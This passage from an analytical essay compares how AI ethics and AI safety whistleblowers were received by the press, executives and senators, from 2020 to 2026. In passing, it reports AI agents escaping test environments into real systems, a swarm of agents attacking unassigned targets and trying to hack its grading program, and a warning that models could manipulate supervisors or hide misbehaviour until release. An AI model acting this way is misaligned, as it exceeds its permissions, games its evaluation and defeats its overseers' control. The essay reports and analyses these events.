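Many people were unimpressed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Leike that before worrying about controlling systems much smarter than people, researchers needed at least a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. He compared Leike to someone in 1925 demanding that engineers urgently make jet airliners safe. He also said he was not surprised that colleagues at OpenAI had wanted to marginalise Leike's team. LeCun is as eminent as Hinton, with whom he shared the prize, so a reader who deferred to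 experts in 2024 could have sided with either of them.

The Times reported that some of the letter's organisers had ties to effective altruism, and that critics accused the movement of promoting doomsday scenarios. Those ties were real and worth reporting. But when people use "effective altruist" as a reason to stop listening, the label works much as "identity politics" did against Gebru, by placing the speaker in a camp and leaving the claim unanswered. LeCun's house cat comparison was rude, but in making it he did address whether the danger was near.

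"Doomer" is the more common insult, and people inside the safety field use it too. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* to avoid "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious thinking about AI risks. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", using language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He did not name the people who had left OpenAI, but they spoke during the period he described, and a sceptical senator could have taken him to mean them. Eight months later, an Anthropic researcher resigned in language much like the kind Amodei had criticised.

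### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had quit Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". "Self-improving" here means that AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

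In other posts, Coxon claimed that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030, while executives and senior researchers choose calmer words for the press. He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were locked in a race because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake. Coxon thought the work was inadequate given the pressure on it, and he objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

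Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported for the Associated Press that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, in *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI’s potential* (2026), gave the same figure as a count of views, which is probably correct, and one person can view a post several times. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the count at 169 million by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation post and about 1 million for that of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026. Even allowing for repeat views, no earlier AI insider had drawn an audience close to this size.

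Coxon then appeared on ABC's Sunday politics programme, and in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) he said that AI development "doesn't look that different from" the Terminator films. Amodei had complained about this kind of comparison in January.

Coxon's colleagues backed him in public while keeping their jobs, which Leike's colleagues had mostly not done. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could come within a few years.

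Coxon had claimed that people who build AI privately fear it could kill everyone, and that it really could. Hubinger's reply nearly settled the first claim, at least for some of Anthropic's senior staff, because he builds AI himself and stated the fear under his own name. His reply was much weaker evidence for the second claim, because he gave a personal estimate with little explanation of how he reached it. Much of the coverage did not distinguish between the two claims.

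paddo thinks the replies explain the enormous audience, since safety researchers had been resigning with the same warning for two years. They surely helped. But other things had changed as well. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. On the very day Coxon resigned, as Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, noted, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. LeCun's line about the house cat would have fallen flat that week. Coxon was asking people to believe something for which they had recently seen a good deal of evidence, while Leike in 2024 had been asking them to look further ahead.

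### Objections to Coxon

Some sceptics questioned Coxon's credentials. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that he had left Anthropic after only four months. paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed about two months. He had also worked on making models more capable, so he had no special expertise in controlling them. News organisations sometimes inflated his record. Fortune's headline on the AP story said he had spent three years at "the lab", and ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher. His short stay weakens his account of Anthropic's culture much more than his claim about what his colleagues believe, because they confirmed that claim themselves.

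Others suspected a campaign, because The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the posts appeared, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. He had evidently briefed the newspaper in advance, as people with an announcement often do. Some critics also alleged links to groups that fund safety advocacy, though paddo considered this charge weak. The timing suggests that part of his early audience came from planning, but none of this affects whether he was right.

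A third complaint was that doomsday talk serves the companies. The AP mentioned sceptics who think AI firms advertise the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, and Coxon denied in his posts that his warning was a "marketing stunt". The suspicion is more plausible for a chief executive with shares to sell than for an employee who, according to Solender, gave up his equity to speak. The investor Azeem Azhar argued that if Anthropic believed in the risk, it should disclose that risk in the prospectus for its share offering.

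Another reaction was fatigue. Emily Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, responded to Coxon by complaining of "another doomsday AI post" that left people anxious and did not tell them what to do. Coxon had suggested a remedy in his sixth post, writing that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but this was a proposal for governments, and Forlini was asking what the public should do.

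### Amodei's answer

Amodei mostly agreed with the warning. On 13 September he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by paddo). The previous day he had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that called for slower progress and gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been told to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

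Amodei and Coxon drew different conclusions from this. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

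Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the plan. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not police itself and that Anthropic was then winning the race it wanted to slow. Coxon had similarly complained that private companies were deciding the matter on their own. Coxon may have got such a friendly answer because an employer can agree with a critic about the danger and still reject the criticism of its own conduct. Gebru, by contrast, had accused Google's managers of silencing people, and they could hardly accept that and carry on as before.

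### Did lawmakers hear Coxon?

Many lawmakers reacted to his posts. Reuters reported that the response was broader than after earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and included politicians who seldom spoke about AI (*‘AI could kill all humans’*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Solender counted dozens of members of Congress calling for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.

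Not all of them believed Coxon. One senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker still backed the select committee, saying it would save staff the trouble of learning about AI.

Most of the bills lawmakers mentioned that week predated his resignation. Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on legislation about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Representative Lori Trahan had recently introduced a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which paddo says he was already drafting. The House had four working days left before the November elections,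 and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres.

The clearest invitation came from the New York City Council. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported on 5 October that he would testify there that day, alongside representatives of major AI companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear while members considered a package of AI bills. This gave him formal standing within a month of resigning, faster than Saunders, but from a body with far less power over AI companies than Congress.

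### What changed after September 2026

President Trump rejected calls for greater oversight on 14 September, PBS News reported in *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in* (2026). Two weeks later, the White House and leading companies signed a voluntary accord that recommended steps similar to Amodei's evaluators. Amodei's essay and the support of rival chief executives came between Coxon's posts and the signing, and either could have mattered more to the White House than a resignation.

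Outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. He also announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and said no incident had prompted the delay. These are bigger changes to how a company builds AI than Google made after 2020 or OpenAI made in 2024.

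It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei published a detailed three-part plan four days after the resignation, and it seems unlikely that he wrote it from scratch that week. His two stated reasons both date from before Coxon left, and OpenAI also linked its call for mandatory national rules on 9 September to its own agents' misbehaviour. Coxon may have led Amodei to publish the essay sooner or made it harder for him to say less. Anthropic did not change its position on the remedy Coxon had raised, pausing AI development, which Amodei still called "both infeasible and undesirable" in November.

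## What happened when both groups testified to the Senate in 2024?

Gebru, Leike and Coxon spoke out in different years, to audiences that knew different amounts about AI. But on 17 September 2024, an AI ethics insider and two insiders from OpenAI testified to the same senators. The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The two had already drafted a framework for AI legislation that proposed licences for companies doing high-risk work and an independent body to oversee them. According to Blumenthal's office, this was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress.

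The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), the official record, lists four witnesses: Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders and David Evan Harris. Gebru was not one of them, and the list does not show whether the subcommittee approached her. Toner was a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023. Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023. He is a useful comparison because he is a man whose work, like Mitchell's, is mostly about present harms.

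The committee listed Toner and Harris by their current jobs but Mitchell as a former Google scientist, although she then worked at Hugging Face. She appeared as an insider because of her job at Google, which had fired her. Her written testimony listed four earlier appearances before groups of lawmakers, beginning with a Democratic caucus panel in July 2023 and including a Senate forum that November. All four took place before Leike left OpenAI, so she did not owe her standing in Washington to the attention his resignation drew.

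### The opening statements

Toner spoke first. She told the senators that outsiders tend to treat human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are entirely serious about building it. She said that many people inside these companies expected to succeed within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three, and that many believed success could, at worst, lead to human extinction. She said she did not know how much time was left herself. She proposed six measures, including transparency rules, independent audits and clearer liability. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, added that she had learned on OpenAI's board how fragile internal guardrails are "when money is on the line".

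Saunders made more direct accusations. He said OpenAI had repeatedly put fast deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and described security flaws that would have let engineers steal its best models. He also discussed o1, a system OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He said it had jumped from failing to qualify for an international computing competition to winning a gold medal. He had spent years training for that competition as a teenager. He called o1 the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

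Harris argued that voluntary rules do not work. In 2018, he said, Facebook tried to cut back on viral videos and lost viewers to TikTok. Both Meta teams he had worked on had since disappeared. He wanted laws that use "shall" rather than "may", with liability for AI companies and hard-to-remove labels in AI-generated content.

Mitchell spoke last and described how she had tried to get caution rewarded at Google. The company rewarded employees for launching things, so she and her colleagues invented something cautious they could launch, a document called a model card that states what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. She cited the parrots paper as an example of the research a company should do before it builds a system. She said the industry had no proper science of how training data affects a model's output, measured its data and models poorly, did too little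 to foresee harm and was not transparent enough. She asked for federal research money and compulsory documentation. She did not accuse Google of anything, and in her written testimony she thanked its executives for their "kindness and support" in letting her start her team.

### Who got the questions

Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, published a lightly edited text of the hearing, so we can count whom the senators questioned and about what. After the opening statements, seven senators raised 22 subjects. The count below credits a subject to a witness if a senator put it to that person by name, alone or with one other witness, or raised it while already questioning that person. Follow-up questions on the same subject are not counted again, and subjects put to the whole panel are credited to nobody. The "answered" column shows how many subjects each witness spoke on, including those where the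 witness volunteered.

| Witness | Put to the witness | Answered | Subjects put to the witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | 6 | 9 | OpenAI's guardrails; its safety processes and Altman's assurances; China; government testing of models; Meta's use of personal data; AI that acts on its own |
| Harris | 5 | 12 | Shrinking safety teams; disclosure of AI-generated content; elections; staff incentives; California's AI laws |
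| Mitchell | 4 | 11 | Journalism; government testing of models; how training data affects output; open-source models |
| Saunders | 1 | 5 | Staff incentives |

Two subjects appear twice because senators asked two witnesses about them. A few others are hard to classify. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was questioning Harris when he moved on to licences and liability, but he seemed willing to hear from anybody, so the table treats those as open questions. Dick Durbin of Illinois asked the panel whether government could really regulate AI, then directed his follow-up questions to Mitchell after she volunteered an answer. Blumenthal cited Mitchell's testimony before asking the panel about images of child sexual abuse. If a looser rule credited Mitchell with those last two subjects, she would have as many as Toner.

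Surprisingly, Blumenthal was the only senator who asked Saunders anything. Saunders did not speak between his opening statement and Blumenthal's second round of questions, by which time six senators had taken a turn. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then addressed him by name, but only to link her remarks to his before turning to Toner. Saunders had resigned in protest seven months earlier, so senators would probably have asked him more if they had simply wanted to hear from safety insiders.

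The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. Blumenthal raised 10 of the 22 subjects, so the totals largely reflect his choices. Each round lasted five minutes, and he missed part of the hearing because of a vote elsewhere in the Senate. Harris gave the most answers partly because he was ready to jump in.

Only two of the 22 questions explicitly concerned human-level AI. Blackburn asked whether the difference between systems that think and systems that act mattered for AGI, and Blumenthal asked at the end when AI would be as smart as people. At least five questions were about harms that had already begun, including election deepfakes, the use of journalists' work without payment and sexual images of children. The senators at this hearing therefore asked more about the ethics field's usual subjects than about the danger that Toner and Saunders had stressed.

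### A witness to misconduct and a technical expert

Blumenthal asked Toner what she meant when she wrote about fragile guardrails. Toner gave two examples, both already public. One was Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, which Kokotajlo had complained about in June. The other was OpenAI's launch of a voice assistant the day before a Google event, while people inside OpenAI worried that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments.

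Hawley then spent his entire turn questioning Toner. He read out Altman's assurance to the same subcommittee the year before that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing them, and asked whether it was accurate. She answered that the description was defensible, but that the important questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. Asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast its research moved. In September 2026, Hawley opened an investigation into the company's handling of agents that had gone rogue, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

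Two Democratic senators questioned Mitchell as an expert and called her "Dr. Mitchell". No senator asked her what Google had done. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked how AI might harm journalism, and Mitchell replied that a model trained on old articles can only describe the past, and that editors who rely on it will spread its biases. Alex Padilla of California asked her to explain in simple terms why developers should study how inputs affect outputs, and she compared training a model to baking a cake without knowing what the eggs do.

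The division was not strict. Senators also asked Toner expert questions about China and AI agents. Blackburn asked her about Meta's plan to train models on British users' posts, though Harris had worked at Meta for five years and was on the same panel. Toner admitted that she had only glanced at the announcement.

The senators asked Toner and Mitchell about what each had brought to the hearing, and this mundane reason probably explains why their questions differed. Toner had recent knowledge of a company whose chief executive had testified to the same senators, and she had written a sentence that invited a follow-up. Mitchell had been out of Google for three and a half years and offered a programme of research and disclosure.

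The sharpest challenge of the afternoon came from another witness, Harris, who said that Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, still hosted versions of an image generator whose training data had included thousands of images of child sexual abuse. He stressed that he respected her work and did not expect her to answer for the company. Mitchell said she had not known and would like to follow up. She explained that researchers may break the law by looking for such images in a dataset. Blumenthal accepted that the issue was not simple, and nobody pressed Mitchell.

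### The dismissal that nobody mentioned

When Blumenthal introduced the witnesses, he said Saunders had resigned because he feared OpenAI was not preparing adequately for advanced AI. He praised Mitchell's "pioneering work on model cards" but did not say how she had left Google. Later he told the panel that all of them "have left companies, AI companies based on concerns about commitment to safety". Nobody corrected him, though this was wrong about Mitchell, whom Google had fired, and loose about Toner, who left OpenAI's board in the upheaval after it removed Altman.

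Nobody mentioned Mitchell's dismissal or said Gebru's name aloud. Gebru appears once in Mitchell's written statement, as the co-lead Mitchell hired. The senators did draw on other people's departures. Hawley cited Toner's reasons for leaving the board, and Blumenthal read out Leike's resignation posts, although Leike was not there.

Senators may have had innocent reasons for not raising the subject. Mitchell left it out of her own testimony and may have preferred to talk about her research. Raising it would also have meant dealing with Google's claim that she had taken confidential files.

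She came closest to it when Blumenthal asked about whistleblowers. She said an employee who considers speaking out is alone against a rich company with lawyers "set up to harm you if you make the smallest move incorrectly". In writing, she went further and argued that companies can easily retaliate and then legally claim they did not, which made the existing protections "virtually meaningless" as far as she could tell. Listeners who knew her history could take this as drawn from experience, while others heard general advice. The subcommittee was discussing retaliation with a witness who said she had suffered it, but never asked her about her own case. This is not testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, since no one doubted her.

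### What the witnesses agreed on

The two groups agreed most clearly on the need to protect whistleblowers. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) presents the statements of Toner, Saunders and Mitchell together. Saunders told the senators about the non-disparagement agreement OpenAI had given him. He wanted a named contact in government and legal protection for employees who suspect a serious risk, even when they do not suspect a crime. Mitchell thought companies should have to explain whistleblowing to new staff. Toner made the same point as the "right to warn" letter about practices that are legal but risky, and added that employees have to guess whether any existing protection applies.

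They also agreed that outsiders should test AI systems. Saunders wanted tests before and after release, with the results shared. Toner suggested that a federal body license auditors. Mitchell thought inspectors could work inside companies under confidentiality agreements, which would address the usual objection about trade secrets. When Padilla asked about a new deal giving the government's AI Safety Institute access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Toner and Mitchell welcomed it, though neither had seen the details.

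Their accounts of life inside the companies also matched. Harris recalled a colleague at Facebook who avoided safety teams because nobody can show a manager the disaster that did not happen. Mitchell said promotions in the industry work the same way, and that people who work on ethics stay too junior to change a company. Saunders said OpenAI would promise customers a release date first and decide how much safety testing to do afterwards. Mitchell also agreed with Leike's criticism of OpenAI and said that responsible AI teams are usually "left out of the room" for important decisions. People from three rival companies, with different worries about AI, described much the same incentives, which makes the complaint more credible than it would be from any one of them.

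Harris made the broadest case for common ground. He had attended conferences run by Stuart Russell, the textbook author, with hundreds of researchers who were trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity. As a sociologist, he found it hard to decide whether they were right. But he found "almost no disagreement" between their policy proposals and his own. Both included liability for AI companies, licensing, registration and labels on AI-generated content.

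In her written testimony, Mitchell gave a technical reason for thinking that present and future dangers have largely the same solutions. She argued that a model is most likely to do something harmful when its training data contains something similar, so developers who studied their data properly could predict both discriminatory text and a system that activates weapons while lying about it. Saunders described a danger that developers might miss even if they knew everything in the training data. Human supervisors train models by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing, so a clever enough system could find new ways to manipulate the supervisors or hide its misbehaviour until release. Independent testing might help with both problems, which may be why the witnesses could agree on it without settling whether present and future dangers have largely the same solutions.

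### The split over AGI

Blumenthal closed by asking for predictions of when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders said he saw at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, and that many colleagues at OpenAI talked similarly. He had not felt comfortable staying at a company that would not take that risk seriously.

Harris told Blumenthal that the answer might not matter much, since the same laws were needed either way. Mitchell questioned the goal of building AGI. She said she did not know what it would mean for a system to have human-level intelligence, and that pursuing AGI might be "inherently problematic" because it leaves open which tasks a system is supposed to do. She would rather see companies build task-specific models, which people can test more rigorously and control more easily.

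Toner did not answer this question, but her written statement contains a reply to Mitchell's point. She conceded that experts disagree over what AGI means, but argued that lawmakers do not need a perfect definition. Companies, she wrote, were spending billions of dollars on machines that could do a growing share of human work, and seemed to be making progress. Mitchell and Toner could both be right, because a company can make dangerous progress towards a goal that is vague and hard to test for.

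Blumenthal sided with Harris on the practical question, saying the date should not matter because abuses were already happening. He was also plainly worried about AGI. In his opening remarks, he had called human-level AI "very far from science fiction" and repeated the forecast of one to three years. His use of Mitchell's testimony on abusive images shows similar trust in her. His remarks are limited evidence, but they indicate that he believed both groups.

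None of the seven senators seriously challenged a factual claim by any witness. Blumenthal and Hawley had invited people likely to support their framework, and Hawley welcomed all four as a corrective to executives with money at stake. Because the hearing was friendly to all the witnesses, it reveals little about whether senators believed one group more than the other. It also cannot show how they would have received Mitchell in 2021, before most of them were paying attention to chatbots.

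### Who led the press reports

Some reporters gave Saunders more prominence than the senators had. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* began with his warnings and quoted him at length, then turned to Toner and gave Mitchell one sentence. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* took its headline from him and covered Mitchell after the other three. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) also quoted him before any other witness.

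Other coverage gave more prominence to Google or to Mitchell. The Hill's *Former Google, OpenAI employees testify before Senate on AI regulation* named Google first, listed all four witnesses and introduced the hearing with the danger of deepfakes in the coming election. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, by an attendee, singled out Mitchell's cake analogy as especially helpful and described her advice on documentation in detail. Whistleblower Network News quoted her at greater length than Saunders. The sample is small, but the reports that led with OpenAI were general technology news, while Mitchell did better with readers interested in how oversight would work.

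Several things favoured Saunders. He spoke second and Mitchell fourth, which matters to a reporter on a deadline. He made a startling forecast and an allegation about a famous company, and he discussed a product announced that month. Harris also appeared after both OpenAI witnesses in TechTarget and The Decoder, so being a man was not enough to put an insider near the top of a story, but he did get more space than Mitchell in TechTarget.

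A month later, an opinion piece in Time made the strongest claim for the hearing's importance. It argued that policymakers had mostly dismissed AGI as hype and that the hearing "might have broken through". Some readers outside Washington were alarmed. *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Haggstrom, 2024), despite its title, called large parts of the testimony deeply troubling. But the Time piece relied on remarks that Blumenthal and Hawley had made before any witness spoke. Blumenthal had clearly read the written statements, so Toner and Saunders may well have influenced him. Hawley, whose remark was not about AGI, was praising all four witnesses for having worked inside AI companies without an executive's interest in painting a rosy picture. They included Mitchell and Harris, whom the Time piece never mentioned.

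## Did the subject of the warnings make the difference?

At the 2024 hearing, senators asked mostly about harms that had already begun, while several technology reporters led with Saunders's forecast of AGI within three years. Those reporters apparently found the forecast more newsworthy, so the simplest explanation for the gap in reception is that extinction makes a bigger news story than discrimination.

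Extinction would threaten everyone who hears the warning, while discrimination by a language model falls on particular groups, to which a senator or an editor may not belong. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects to ranking dangers this way. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people are already at risk from AI. She argued that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then. Her objection is moral, but it also implies that powerful people will respond sooner to a danger they share.

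Extinction is also easy to turn into a story. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar said that books on superintelligence by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories". The scholar added that a danger can be easy to talk about without being the greatest one.

The two subjects also differ in how much risk a company takes by agreeing with the warning. Gebru and Mitchell were warning about a kind of product Google already used, so a manager who agreed would have given material to regulators and lawyers. Simonite reported that Google's internal critique of their paper insisted the company had engineered its own uses to avoid the problems. Altman and Amodei could agree with Leike and Coxon at less risk, because nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The difference is only one of degree, since Leike and Saunders also accused OpenAI of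 things it was doing at the time, such as giving a safety team too little computing power.

### Why present harms should be easier to believe

One could just as reasonably predict the opposite result. Gebru and her coauthors cited a Facebook mistranslation that had already led to a Palestinian man's arrest, which anyone could look up. Forecasts of human extinction could not be checked against a past case. A hearer who matched belief to evidence, as Fricker recommends, should have accepted the claims about bias more readily than the forecasts.

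Many people who heard Gebru's warnings believed them, including AI researchers who found the "Stochastic Parrots" paper uncontroversial. But because specialists already accepted the warnings, news coverage focused on her dismissal instead. The subject may therefore have made Gebru's warnings easier to believe but less newsworthy than Saunders's.

Extinction warnings also met plenty of open disbelief. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a week later The Washington Post ran an article calling the danger "purely hypothetical". *Big bang, low bar* quotes both and disputes the *Nature* editorial. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems,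 though the committee could not rule out a catastrophe.

In *When AI goes rogue* (2026), an article reprinted in The Star, a New York Times journalist recalls meeting Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in May 2026. Soares was baffled that more reporters were not covering the threat from AI. The journalist did not cover it either, because mass unemployment and the politics of data centres seemed more pressing. By August, the same journalist was writing about AI going rogue. The subject had not changed, but OpenAI's models had since broken out of a test, so there was now an event to report.

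Sharma, Leike and Coxon all resigned over the dangers of advanced AI, yet Coxon's announcement drew a far larger audience than the other two. Their shared subject cannot explain that difference either.

There is less systematic evidence on news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, write that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, citing a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins. That fits the idea that editors like frightening stories. But the study looked at headlines about AI in general and does not compare how the press treated the two groups of insiders. Because it dates from 2023, it also cannot cover either the dismissals at Google or the departures from OpenAI.

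### Gebru's case that extinction talk is marketing

Gebru thinks AI companies benefit from warnings about superintelligence. In her October 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, she accused executives such as Altman, Musk and Amodei of marketing faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". Companies can be liable under existing law for the damage a faulty product causes, but a superintelligence sounds like something new that needs new rules. The companies then offer to help write those rules or to police themselves. Gebru calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

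She developed the point a month later in an interview with the journalist Gil Durán, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She said she hears a "coded message" in the warnings: the technology will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the rhetoric to defence contracts and to the share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. She had made the argument about responsibility before, when she told The Markup that people who call language models intelligent help companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems".

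Others made similar arguments after Coxon resigned. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, applied the argument to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and got into outside computer systems. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she said that basic engineering practices would have prevented this, and that talk of models going "rogue" was a "convenient framing" that let OpenAI avoid blame while making its products look unstoppable.

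The obvious reply is that the people who quit were not selling anything. Amrith Ramkumar, a journalist discussing Coxon's resignation on the public television station TPT, said that the venture capitalist and presidential adviser David Sacks also accuses Anthropic of using gloomy claims to capture its regulators. Ramkumar then pointed out that Coxon had left the company and did not necessarily stand to gain from the regulations. Saunders had asked the Senate for mandatory outside testing and an independent oversight body, which is close to the opposite of self-policing.

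One of Gebru's recollections also complicates the charge. She told Durán that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI and not climate change, and he answered that only AI could kill every single person. That was years before anyone was selling chatbots. Gebru takes his answer as a sign of how billionaires think, and she may be right, but it also suggests that some of them believe their own warnings.

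Part of her argument is also hard to test because it fits both a company selling shares and a company refusing to sell them, so it does not predict much. She told Durán that the companies had been amplifying the danger with their share offerings in mind, and also that they were now using that danger as an excuse not to go ahead. Two weeks later, Anthropic went public in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever.

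Her account best explains why executives can safely agree with people like Coxon. It is less convincing as a criticism of the people who resigned, although a sincere warning from a former employee can still make the employer's product sound impressive.

### Does worry about extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of the safety field often say that it takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Talent, money and attention are limited, the argument goes, so spending them on unlikely disasters postpones justice for marginalised communities. They pair it with the scoping argument, a complaint from engineers that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system. If that complaint is common, the ethics insiders' subject may have hurt them by sounding impractical as well as less frightening. This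 doesn't explain Mitchell's case well, though, because her model cards are a very practical remedy.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 3,000 split evenly between Britain and the United States; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The second began four days after Leike explained his resignation and the third nine days after the "right to warn" letter, so some participants may already have seen real warnings in the news.

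Each participant belonged to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

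The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks an effect that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Participants' rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
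| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it. They did not consistently rate immediate harms lower, and in February they rated AI as more capable of causing those too. The best evidence that the extinction warnings distracted people from immediate harms is a 0.42-point drop in the ratings of those harms in May. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and there was no such drop in the larger June experiment. In June, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and the two as about equally serious if they happened.

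The experiments are good evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger makes readers worry less about another. They are weaker evidence about newspapers or committees, because a participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, while an editor has only one front page and a subcommittee has only a few witness seats. The participants also rated dangers, not the people warning about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open how institutions set agendas, award money, choose experts and decide what to regulate. California's SB 53, which protects employees who report catastrophic risks, is an example of such an institutional decision.

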